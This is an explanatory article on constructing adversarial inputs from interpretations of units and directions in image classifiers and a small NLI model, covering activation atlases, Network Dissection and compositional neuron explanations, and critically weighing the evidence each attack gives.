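# Adversarial inputs built from interpretations of features in vision and language models

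## How a description of a unit becomes a prediction about an input

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most come from automated search, in which a program keeps altering an image or a text until the model errs. Others come from interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute. A researcher starts from a description of some part of the network, works out what input should confuse the model if the description is right, and then makes that input.

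OpenAI's paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a neuron in CLIP, the company's model for matching images with text, that responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the written string "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that neuron.

People build adversarial inputs from descriptions of neurons partly to find mistakes that an ordinary test set may not reveal. They also do it to test the description, because the attack should probably fail if the description is wrong. It is less clear how much a successful attack proves, and that depends on what happens in the model between the input and the answer.

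### A classifier with two units

A neural network computes its output in layers of units, also called neurons or, in image networks, channels. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the input. In the last step, a classifier uses class weights to turn the activations into one score per class. A class weight determines how much a unit's activation raises or lowers the score of a class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

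Take an invented classifier with two classes, "dog" and "car", and two units. One unit is active on fur, the other on wheels. Write *f* and *w* for their activations, and let the class weights be these:

- dog score = 2*f* − 1*w*
- car score = −1*f* + 3*w*

A photograph of a dog gives *f* = 3 and *w* = 0.2. The dog score is 5.8 and the car score is −2.4, so the answer is "dog". A small picture of a wheel is then pasted into a corner, leaving the dog as visible as before. If this raises *w* to 2.5 while *f* stays at 3, the dog score drops to 3.5, the car score rises to 4.5, and the answer becomes "car". With the usual softmax function, which makes each class's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score, the probability of "dog" falls from above 99.9% to about 27%.

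The answer flips when 4*w* is greater than 3*f*, which for this photograph means a wheel activation above 2.25. If the wheel raised *w* only to 2, the answer would still be "dog", by a score of 4 to 3.

The pasted wheel may also cover part of the dog. If this lowers *f* to 2, then *w* = 1.6 is enough to produce "car", and the change is partly due to the covering. To find out how much, the researcher needs a control input, such as a plain grey square of the same size in the same place. If the square leaves *f* at 2 and *w* at 0.2, the answer is still "dog", by 3.8 to −1.4, so the wheel contributed to the change.

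Real networks have hundreds of units in a layer, and the plain weighted sum holds only at the last step. For earlier layers, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) used a linear estimate, multiplying each activation by the rate at which the class score changes as that activation rises. This estimate is probably least accurate for large changes like those an attack makes.

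A feature, meaning a property that a network represents, need not belong to a single unit either. It can correspond to a direction, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. In the toy classifier, the direction 4*w* − 3*f* decides the answer. OpenAI reported that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that a direction or something more complicated represents the city.

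### Where the descriptions come from

The toy classifier came with the descriptions "fur" and "wheels", but in a trained network someone has to find a description for each unit, usually in one of three ways.

The simplest is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this down as a search over a set of held-out images *I*:

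x′ = argmax over x in *I* of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations in a layer and eᵢ is the vector that picks out unit *i*. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction and found that the top images looked just as related to one another, both for handwritten digits and for the photo classifier AlexNet, so similar-looking top images are weak evidence that a unit is special. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, later described random directions as often interpretable, but less often than single units. Top images also cannot separate things that tend to appear together. Photographs that contain wheels often contain roads too, for example, and the top images alone cannot show which of the two activates the unit.

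Feature visualisation is meant to separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with those causes. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, changes the image a little in that direction, and repeats. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, so Olah and colleagues treat the method as establishing a causal link and use dataset examples to check what the unit responds to in practice. Without constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but has no recognisable content. To get a readable picture, researchers add constraints, such as jittering and rotating the image between steps.

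A single picture can still be misleading. For one unit of the image classifier GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), *Feature Visualization* shows a picture that looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, so "fur texture" was a better description. Dataset examples supported this description and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The spoon is close to an adversarial input, because anyone who has the description "fur texture" can predict that some objects other than dogs will activate the unit.

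Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) attacked feature visualisation itself in *Don't trust your eyes*. They wired six units together so that the final unit responds to feathers in natural photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. Manipulating the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such a circuit is unlikely to occur in an ordinary network, but their more worrying finding was that even unmodified networks process feature visualisations and natural images largely along different paths through the layers. A description based only on optimised pictures may therefore fail to predict how a unit responds to a pasted photograph.

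The third way is to match units against a list of labelled concepts, a method set out in *Network Dissection* (2017). Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version to a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1%. A separate model outlined 1,825 concepts in the same images, and they named the unit after the concept whose outline best overlapped its regions, as measured by intersection over union. Unit 150 was named "airplane". No training label named airplanes, but a threshold on that unit's activation separated the airplane classes of another dataset from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

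The overlap for unit 150 was only 9.0%, and low scores are typical. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best examples shown in the original work reach at most 30%, and that in the most interpretable network only a small fraction of units score above 4% with any concept. The labels are also incomplete for an attacker's purposes, because *Network Dissection* keeps only the top-ranked label for each unit, although one unit may detect several concepts, and it cannot identify a concept that is missing from the dataset.

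### Units with several meanings

The labels that such a method drops can matter a great deal, because many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The standard example, again from InceptionV1, is a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars share some subtle visual property and concluded that they do not, because feature visualisation produces whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts.

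They also traced how one such case arises. One layer of the network contains a unit for cars alone, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They called this superposition and proposed that it lets a network store more features than it has units, with little harm as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together. Polysemantic units also occur in language models. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work on a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

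An attacker can supply the combination that was rare in training. Suppose the wheel unit in the toy classifier also responds to clock faces. The class weights don't depend on what activated the unit, so a clock pasted beside the dog should push the answer towards "car", which nobody would guess from the class names. Single-meaning units also allow attacks, but those tend to be obvious. Polysemantic units are the main reason some researchers have moved from units to directions, for example with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

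### Two links

The prediction that adding a clock to a picture of a dog will make the model label it a car depends on two claims. The first, the input link, is that the clock raises the unit's activation. The second, the output link, is that the higher activation shifts the scores enough to change the label.

All three ways of finding a description provide evidence about the input link. To study the output link, a researcher has to look at class weights or intervene on the unit and see how the answer changes. Bau and colleagues intervened by ablating units, which means setting them to zero. For the class "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Ablating those four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Ablating the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while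 accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

That is good evidence that the network relies on these units to classify pictures of ski resorts. But an attack raises a unit's activation in a picture of something else to make the network classify it as a ski resort, and ablation does not test whether that works.

A description of what activates a unit may not describe how the unit affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show a language-model feature that is active on sentences about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested machine-written descriptions of neurons and found that the neurons had little to no causal effect on the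 concepts the descriptions named.

A failed attack therefore does not show which link between the description and the prediction was wrong. Even when an attack succeeds, it may not have worked through the unit, because pasting in a clock also changes the activations of many other units, and any of them could have shifted the scores.

### Attacks that need no description

The best-known adversarial inputs skip all of this. Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as an optimisation problem over pixels. Given an image *x*, a classifier *f* and a target class *l*, find the smallest change *r* that does the job:

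minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" used a standard gradient-based optimiser to find approximately the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, too small to see, yet the network labelled a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". As a control, random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier right 51% of the time, whereas adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong made it wrong every time. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data.

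Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks. In a weighted sum over many thousands of pixels, tiny changes to each pixel add up to a large change if they all have the right sign. They also used this explanation to derive a fast way to compute adversarial images. Theorists are still working on the question, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

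This procedure doesn't require anyone to know what a unit responds to, but it still changes the units' activations. Bau and colleagues examined the activations for an image of a ski resort that a pixel-level attack had caused a model to classify as a bedroom. Activations had fallen in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and risen in those for beds, heads and sofas, at places in the image with no bed, head or sofa. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones most important to the original and target classes. The attack works through the output link but contradicts the input link, because the bed unit is active without a bed. Its success doesn't support the description "bed", and if anything counts against it.

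An adversarial patch is closer in appearance to a pasted wheel or clock. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility and optimised a sticker:

p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator *A* pastes the patch *p* into image *x* at location *l* after a transformation *t*, such as rotation or resizing. The expectation E averages over random images, locations and transformations, so the finished patch has to produce the target class ŷ almost anywhere. In one demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch printed as a sticker and placed beside the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

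The control was a picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same range of sizes, and it worked far less well than the adversarial patch. The same comparison is useful for attacks built from interpretations, because anyone can paste in a picture of the target class. If an object chosen using the interpretation works no better, the interpretation has added little.

### What to ask of each attack

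Gradient search can find inputs that fool a network without using any description of its units, so a high success rate is weak evidence that a description is right. How the researchers found the inputs matters much more.

1. What did they interpret? A description of one unit makes a narrower claim than a description of a direction, or of everything that separates two classes.
2. Did the interpretation come before the attack? Once a clock is known to turn dogs into cars, it is easy to find some unit that responds to clocks.
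3. How many attempts did they make? Suppose any odd object pasted into a given photograph has a 5% chance of producing the target class. Somebody who tries twenty objects then has a 64% chance of at least one success, with no insight into the network whatever.
4. What were the controls? A grey square tests for covering, a picture of the target class tests whether the interpretation was needed, and an unrelated object of similar size and contrast tests whether any distraction would have done.
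5. Did they measure the unit's activation on the altered input? Without that number the input link is an assumption, even when the attack works every time.

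## The activation atlas and the baseball that turns a whale into a shark

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published in March 2019 by researchers at Google and OpenAI, introduced the activation atlas, a map of what one layer of an image classifier represents. The researchers used the atlas to choose objects that should fool the classifier when pasted into a photograph. In one case, adding a small picture of a baseball changed the classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

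The classifier was InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

### From a million photographs to a map

InceptionV1 applies the same units to every patch of an image, so one photograph produces hundreds of activation vectors in each layer. Each vector lists how active the layer's units are at one patch, and may contain 512 numbers. Earlier work had drawn a picture for each vector, but only for one photograph at a time. To get an overview of a whole layer, Carter and colleagues did the following:

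1. They ran one million random images from the ImageNet training set through the network. From each image they kept one vector, taken at a random position away from the edges.
2. They laid the million vectors out on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. They drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors within each cell.
4. For each average, they optimised an image to produce a similar pattern of activations, and put that image in the cell.
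5. They estimated how much the vectors in each cell raise or lower the score of each class, and labelled the cell with the class it supports most.

The fourth step is feature visualisation with a modified objective. Write *v* for the cell's average and *h* for the activations that the image under construction produces. The usual objective for a direction is the dot product *h* · *v*. The atlas images instead maximise

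(*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so an image scores higher when its units are active in the right proportions. Suppose a fur unit and a wheel unit are equally active in a cell's average, *v* = (1, 1). An image with plenty of fur and no wheel, *h* = (4, 0), has a dot product of 4, while an image with some of each, *h* = (1.5, 1.5), has a dot product of only 3. The usual objective therefore gives the image without a wheel a higher score. With *n* = 2, that image scores 2 and the mixed image scores 3.

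The proportions matter because the atlas is meant to show combinations of units. The researchers argued that a network rarely uses units in isolation, although studying single units would in theory be enough, since every activation vector is built from them. They compared units to the letters of the alphabet, which give less insight into what English can express than common words do. A unit that responds to both cats and cars will contribute to cat cells and car cells, alongside different units in each. A cell's picture therefore describes a direction in the layer rather than any one unit.

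For the fifth step, the researchers used the linear estimate described earlier. The attribution of a vector *h* to a class *c* is

a(*h*, *c*) = *h* · ∇ₕ logit(*c*)

where the logit is the class score before softmax and ∇ₕ stands for its rates of change with the activations. A cell's attribution is the average over its vectors. The relationship between activations and scores is linear in mixed5b, the last layer before the scores, so the estimate should be good there. In early layers the attributions are small and the top classes fairly arbitrary.

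Attributions also show how classes share parts. In a middle layer, the areas that support "fireboat" contain windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". The two classes differ mainly in their backgrounds, which are water for "fireboat" and buildings for "streetcar".

### Comparing two classes

A map of everything in a layer is hard to search for mistakes, so the researchers also made class activation atlases, which contain only the vectors relevant to one class. They selected these vectors in two ways. The first keeps a vector only if it supports that class more than any other. The second keeps any vector that strongly supports the class, even if it supports another class more. The second is probably better for finding attacks, because an attacker is looking for features that mainly belong to another class.

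To see what separates two similar classes, they put both in one picture. The horizontal position of a vector is the difference between its attributions to the two classes:

d(*h*) = a(*h*, great white shark) − a(*h*, grey whale)

The vertical axis groups similar vectors together. If the linear estimate holds, vectors far out on the shark side should move the network's answer from whale to shark. The plot provides evidence about the output link, which is the effect of an activation on the answer. The picture in each cell suggests what input would produce the activation.

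### The baseball

In Carter's post on Google's research blog, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the atlas for "great white shark" contains the expected water and triangular fins, but also something that looks like a baseball. According to MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a copy of a WIRED article, the researchers noticed the baseball-like shape while browsing the images for whales and sharks, and it could also pass for a shark's jaws.

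They concluded that one detector was responding to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. They based this on how the picture looked and on the detector's attribution in mixed5b, which pointed to all sorts of balls, with "baseball" at the top.

If that is right, a real baseball should activate the detector, and the detector should raise the shark score more than the whale score. The researchers took an ImageNet photograph labelled "grey whale" and added a picture of a baseball. With a small baseball, the top answer became "great white shark". As they made the ball larger, it became "baseball".

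The article calls the patch small but gives no measurements, though MacSurfer compares it to a postage stamp in one corner. The text gives the order in which the answers changed, but the class scores appear only in the figures.

The effect of size seems odd at first. The detector supports "baseball" more than "great white shark", so why does the shark win at all? The likely reason is that a photograph of a whale already contains much of the evidence for a shark, such as water and a dark shape breaking the surface. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Let *b* be the activation of the stitching detector, and let the scores be:

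- grey whale: 6
- great white shark: 5 + *b*
- baseball: 3*b*

Without a ball, *b* is 0 and "whale" has the highest score. Between *b* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, "shark" scores highest, and above 2.5, "baseball" does. The whale and shark scores start close together, so the attack needs a ball large enough to put "shark" ahead but too small to make "baseball" the top label. In a photograph of a kitchen, the same ball would probably produce "baseball" or no change, because nothing else in the picture supports "shark".

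Hardly anyone who hadn't seen the atlas would think to paste a baseball beside a whale, though they might think to try a picture of a shark.

### Air tanks and noodles

Comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" gave a similar result. The researchers saw clear tubes and bird-like creatures on the snorkel side, and shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba side. The metallic icon had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". They inferred that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks, and added an object resembling the icon to a photograph labelled "snorkel". A blog post by the computer vendor Exxact describes the object as a patch from a picture of a train. Carter and colleagues called such detectors "multi-use" features, meaning that they react to very different things that look alike. Studying combinations of units instead of single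 units had evidently not eliminated double meanings.

The third pair was "frying pan" and "wok". Most of the differences were unsurprising. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes the frying pans as more squarish and the woks as rounder and deeper. But the wok side also contained something like noodles, with a strong attribution to the class "carbonara". When the researchers pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, the score for the original class fell less than it had with the earlier patches. They thought this made sense because the noodle icons were nearer the centre of the plot and so had a smaller difference in attribution. This hints that the plot can predict an attack's strength as well as its direction, but the evidence is weak because the researchers offered the explanation after seeing the result and had only three examples.

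The noodle and baseball examples also show different kinds of mistake. Noodles do tend to appear in woks, and the researchers suspected that the training set contained more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI considered this the more interesting case because the network had learned to use something that correlates with the right answer but does not cause it, much as a model might learn a social bias. More photographs of noodles in frying pans might well correct the wok error. Baseballs don't tend to appear near sharks, so to correct the shark error the network would have to learn to tell stitching from teeth.

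### How often the patches worked

One altered photograph is weak evidence, so the researchers made ten patches for each pair of classes, including the one from the worked example, and tried them on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the original class. The patches changed the model's answer to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image raised the rate to about 1 in 2.

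That is a surprisingly small rise. If each corner were an independent attempt with a 40% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed about 87% of the time, even without varying the patch's size. The patch seems to work almost anywhere on some photographs and nowhere on others, perhaps because the network is much more confident in its original answer for those others.

The success rates also differ a lot between patches. OpenAI reported that noodles in the corner fool the model 45% of the time, and that some attacks based on multi-use features succeed up to 93% of the time. Because the overall rate is between 40% and 50%, some of the other patches must fail on most images.

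To control for the effect of covering part of the image, the researchers compared each attack with a patch of random noise. The text gives no success rate for the noise. Even a clear difference would leave other explanations open, because noise differs from a baseball in nearly every respect. A plain white ball of the same size would test whether the stitching matters, and a tennis ball would test whether any ball would work. The article reports neither comparison. Its text also doesn't report how active the stitching detector became once the baseball was added, so the claim that the attack worked through that detector is plausible but not supported by a reported measurement.

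It is also unclear how many attempts failed. The researchers said that not every comparison reveals such a patch, that some icons may have no effect, and that they had tested only one model. A thousand classes make 499,500 possible pairs, and the researchers didn't report how many they looked through to find the three they describe. Because the success rates cover only attacks they selected, they are weak evidence of how often an atlas leads to one.

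The atlas researchers described patches from gradient search as far more effective than their own. Human inspection is also not the best way to find such objects in bulk. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* and found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet attacks they knew of. The better argument for the atlas is that the atlas researchers knew of no such patches until the class atlases suggested them.

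### Whether people agree on the pictures

A person still has to decide what each cell shows. Olah, a co-author, told the reporter in *Shark or Baseball?* that in interpretability work "maybe you're fooling yourself" by seeing familiar concepts that aren't there. But when Carter took some of the pictures to his daughter's second-grade class, the children quickly recognised one blob as a dog's ear.

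*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Computational Pathology* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test, in which four pathologists named what they saw in atlases built for a model that classifies microscope images of tissue. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 for broad groups of cancers, 0.58 for nine types of colorectal tissue and 0.11 for finer subclasses of cancer. The pathologists also disagreed more about real images of the classes that overlapped in the atlas, so some of the disagreement comes from the classes themselves being hard to tell apart. Pictures of a baseball or noodles are presumably at the easy end of this range, and an attack that depended on a finer distinction would start from a much less reliable interpretation.

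### What the sample leaves out

An atlas can only contain activations from the images someone ran through the network. Carter and colleagues acknowledged this limit and said the data should come from the distribution of interest and be plentiful enough to cover it. They generally used a million activations, though 100,000 were often enough. They also noticed that the people in their atlas had rather uniform skin, and suspected that this reflected the training photographs.

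If no sampled image activates a feature, the feature has no cell. The network may still respond to it, and an attacker may still be able to use it, but nobody will find it by studying the atlas. An atlas without suspicious cells is therefore poor evidence that a network is safe from pasted objects.

Rare features in the data can also disappear from the atlas. Suppose an object appears in 100 of the million images and fills 5% of the positions in each. With one random position per image, the sample will contain about five vectors from that object. Those five may fall into a cell with many others, and the average will hardly show them. The researchers warned that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features. They also warned that UMAP and its alternative t-SNE can produce different layouts from the same activations.

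Another gap, which the researchers acknowledged, is that an atlas offers little help in thinking about combinations of units that nobody has sampled. A few hundred units can combine in far more ways than any sample contains. The baseball attack partly avoided this problem because balls and whales were both in the training data, and only their appearance together in one photograph was new.

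## Logical descriptions of neurons, and the images and sentences built from them

A person has to interpret the pictures in an activation atlas. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) had a program describe neurons with logical formulas over labelled concepts. It described one unit in a scene classifier as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They then used such formulas to alter photographs and sentences so that the models would misclassify them.

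Mu and Andreas's method extends *Network Dissection*, which labels each unit with a single concept. For unit 106 that concept is "bullring". Their longer formula also covers tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

### From activations to a formula

The scene classifier was a ResNet-18, a common type of image network, trained on the Places365 dataset. Mu and Andreas described the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. They used photographs in which people had outlined 1,105 concepts, such as "street", "flower", "headboard" and "pink". For each unit, they did the following:

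1. They stretched the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of the photograph, which gives every pixel a value.
2. They chose a threshold that only 0.5% of pixels exceed across the whole dataset, and counted those pixels as active.
3. They scored every concept by its intersection over union (IoU) with the active pixels.
4. They kept the ten best formulas, joined each one to further concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT, scored the results, and again kept the best ten. They repeated this until the formulas reached a maximum length.

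The last step is a beam search, which scores only about 33,000 formulas in each round rather than all of the roughly 12 billion formulas of three concepts.

If *N* is the set of active pixels and *L* is the set of pixels where the formula is true, the score is

IoU = |*N* ∩ *L*| / |*N* ∪ *L*|

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pixels, so that 50 of them are active. These invented counts show how a formula can grow:

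| Formula | Pixels where it is true | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 40 | 40/210 = 0.19 |
| water OR river | 230 | 46 | 46/234 = 0.20 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 150 | 40 | 40/160 = 0.25 |

The real scores for unit 483 rose in the same order. Mu and Andreas report 0.14 for "water", 0.15 with "river" added and 0.16 with blue also excluded, although another figure in the paper gives 0.13 for the full formula.

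In the invented example, excluding blue raised the IoU even though the unit was active on 6 of the 80 blue pixels. Excluding a region raises the IoU whenever the ratio of active to inactive pixels inside it is lower than the current IoU. So "AND NOT blue" means that the unit is strongly active less often on blue water than on other water, though it can still be active on some blue water.

The threshold makes high IoU scores difficult to reach. If all 50 active pixels were among the 200 water pixels, the label "water" would score only 50/200 = 0.25, because most water pixels would be inactive. A formula that is true everywhere would score 0.005. At 0.16, the formula for unit 483 does much better than that, but it falls far short of predicting exactly when the unit is active.

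### How far to trust a formula

The mean IoU over all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, a gain of 68%, and longer formulas added little. Some gain was almost inevitable, because a search that allows ten concepts can still choose just one. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warned that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially and proposed several measures to use alongside it. Mu and Andreas don't describe checking the formulas on a second set of images, so part of the gain may come from overfitting to the first set.

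They also inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, like the unit with the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words are clearly related, such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". Another 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, as unit 483 does.

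The remaining 28 had formulas whose terms seem unrelated until someone looks at the images. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Another inspector might have missed the rails and called the unit polysemantic. The paper doesn't report a second person checking these judgements, so the 31% is probably rough.

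The beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU for a given maximum length. With formulas of three concepts, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The difference in IoU was usually small. For the ResNet-18 units on which the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

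Their finding about "AND NOT" clauses matters more for attacks. Beam search gave one unit the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This implies that a ball pit in a dining room would leave the unit inactive, but no image in the dataset shows one, so the evidence for the exclusion comes only from flowers. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the same images equally well but predicts that a ball pit in a dining room would activate the unit. For unit 483, by contrast, excluding blue water changed the score, so the dataset must contain some.

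### Four altered photographs

The units of the last layer feed directly into the class scores, so Mu and Andreas used the class weights to choose their targets. For a scene class, they looked up the units with the largest weights and read their formulas. Many made sense, such as those of the units for houses and staircases that support "fire escape". They looked for formulas that contained an odd concept or reflected a correlation that shouldn't matter, and changed a photograph accordingly.

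*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* tests the altered photographs on the ResNet-18 it studies and on three other networks trained on Places365. All four networks gave the original class before the photographs were altered. The slides for a talk of the same title list their answers to the altered versions (Mu, 2020).

| Original class | Change | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
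|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swimming hole | water recoloured blue | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
| corridor | igloo added | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
| forest path | washing machines added | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |
| street | cradle added | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |

The swimming hole example differs from the other three because the attack is meant to make a unit less active. Unit 483 is among the strongest contributors to "swimming hole". The slides show three such units, with weights between 0.27 and 0.38. If blue water lowers unit 483's activation, the score for "swimming hole" should fall. The formula does not predict "grotto" in particular. That class presumably either scored second before the change or gained from the blue water through other units.

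The attack also relies on the part of the formula with the least support, since excluding blue raised the IoU by only 0.01. Mu and Andreas don't report unit 483's activation before and after the recolouring. Even if it fell, a second unit may have changed too, because the search gave that unit the same three-concept formula. Recolouring the water brown by a similar amount would be a useful control. If the network still predicted "swimming hole", the attack would depend on blue specifically rather than on any unusual colour.

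The formula describes only the pixels with the top 0.5% of activations, but weaker activations also affect the class score because a ResNet-18 averages each unit over the whole picture before applying the class weights. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), masking lower activations changes a network's predictions about as much as masking the highest ones. La Rosa and colleagues therefore divided each unit's activations into ranges and searched for a separate formula for each range. A unit can have quite different formulas in different ranges. In the lowest range, most units get the same vague formulas, such as "sky OR blue".

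The igloo attack targets a unit with the short formula "martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain", which contributes to "clean room" and also responds to igloos. A clean room is a very white laboratory or factory room, so the unit may be another that detects an unlabelled visual property, perhaps smooth pale surfaces. A fountain in the corridor should also push the answer towards "clean room" if the formula is right, and so should a white refrigerator if the guess about pale surfaces is right, but Mu and Andreas report only the igloo.

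The formula behind the cradle attack, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", suggests an even easier test that doesn't require pasting anything into an image. Street photographs often contain buses. If a bus activates this unit as much as a cradle does, street photographs with buses should be mistaken for fire escapes more often than those without.

After a conference reviewer asked how much the attacks depend on the size and position of the pasted picture, Mu and Andreas varied both for the igloo, the washing machines and the cradle. When the pasted picture was too small, the original class usually remained. Above that size, the igloo attack was fairly reliable and the cradle attack less so. Some placements produced a third class, such as "aqueduct". The test shows that the attacks work at more than one position, but unlike Carter and colleagues, Mu and Andreas didn't measure a success rate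 over many photographs.

### When other networks make the same mistake

Blue water changed the prediction of all four networks, and three of them predicted "grotto". This agreement is not strong support for the formula, because unit 483 exists only in the ResNet-18. The other networks have their own units, which Mu and Andreas did not describe for these attacks. All four networks share the same training data, and Mu and Andreas took the consistent mistake as a sign of a bias in that data. Perhaps the swimming holes in Places365 rarely have blue water while the grottos often do. Counting how often blue water appears in the training photographs of each would test this directly.

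If the bias exists, many units could encode it, and the attack on ResNet-18 would work whether or not unit 483 was the important one. Transfer therefore supports a claim about the dataset more than the description of the unit. Pixel-level attacks, which use no description, often transfer too.

The igloo shows the opposite pattern. Only ResNet-18 answered "clean room", so Mu and Andreas concluded that the mistake was an artefact of that model. The result fits a peculiar unit in ResNet-18 better than a general resemblance between igloos and clean rooms, which should have misled the other networks too. However, this is only one photograph, and the igloo did change the answers of two other networks. ResNet-50 answered "igloo", which was reasonable for a picture that contained one.

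The washing machines don't fit either explanation well. Three networks classified them as "viaduct", but washing machines and viaducts surely don't appear together in many photographs, so an ordinary correlation in the data is unlikely to be the cause. The row of round openings may look like a row of arches. If so, different networks can make the same mistake because two objects look alike, as with the baseball and the shark.

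### "Nobody but the ladies are cooking"

Mu and Andreas used the same method on a language model, a small recurrent network trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,000 sentence pairs. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

They described units in the last hidden layer, again directly before the class scores. The concepts were whether a common word or a part of speech appeared in the premise or the hypothesis, and how many words the two sentences shared. Another operator, NEIGHBORS, is true if the sentence contains any of the five words closest to a given word in an existing map of word meanings. They counted a unit as active when its activation was above zero, and computed IoU over sentence pairs instead of pixels.

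Four attacks appear in the paper:

| Unit and its main words | Weights for entailment, neutral, contradiction | Change to the sentences | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39: "nobody" | −0.117, −0.053, 0.047 | "Nobody but" added to the hypothesis | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 133: words near "couch", "inside" | −0.125, −0.024, 0.088 | "near a couch" added to the hypothesis | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
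| 15: "sitting", "sleeping" | −0.083, −0.059, 0.086 | a detail removed from the premise | contradiction → neutral | contradiction, unchanged |
| 941: "inside", "indoors" | 0.086, −0.030, −0.023 | "station" replaced by "pool" in the premise | entailment → neutral | entailment, unchanged |

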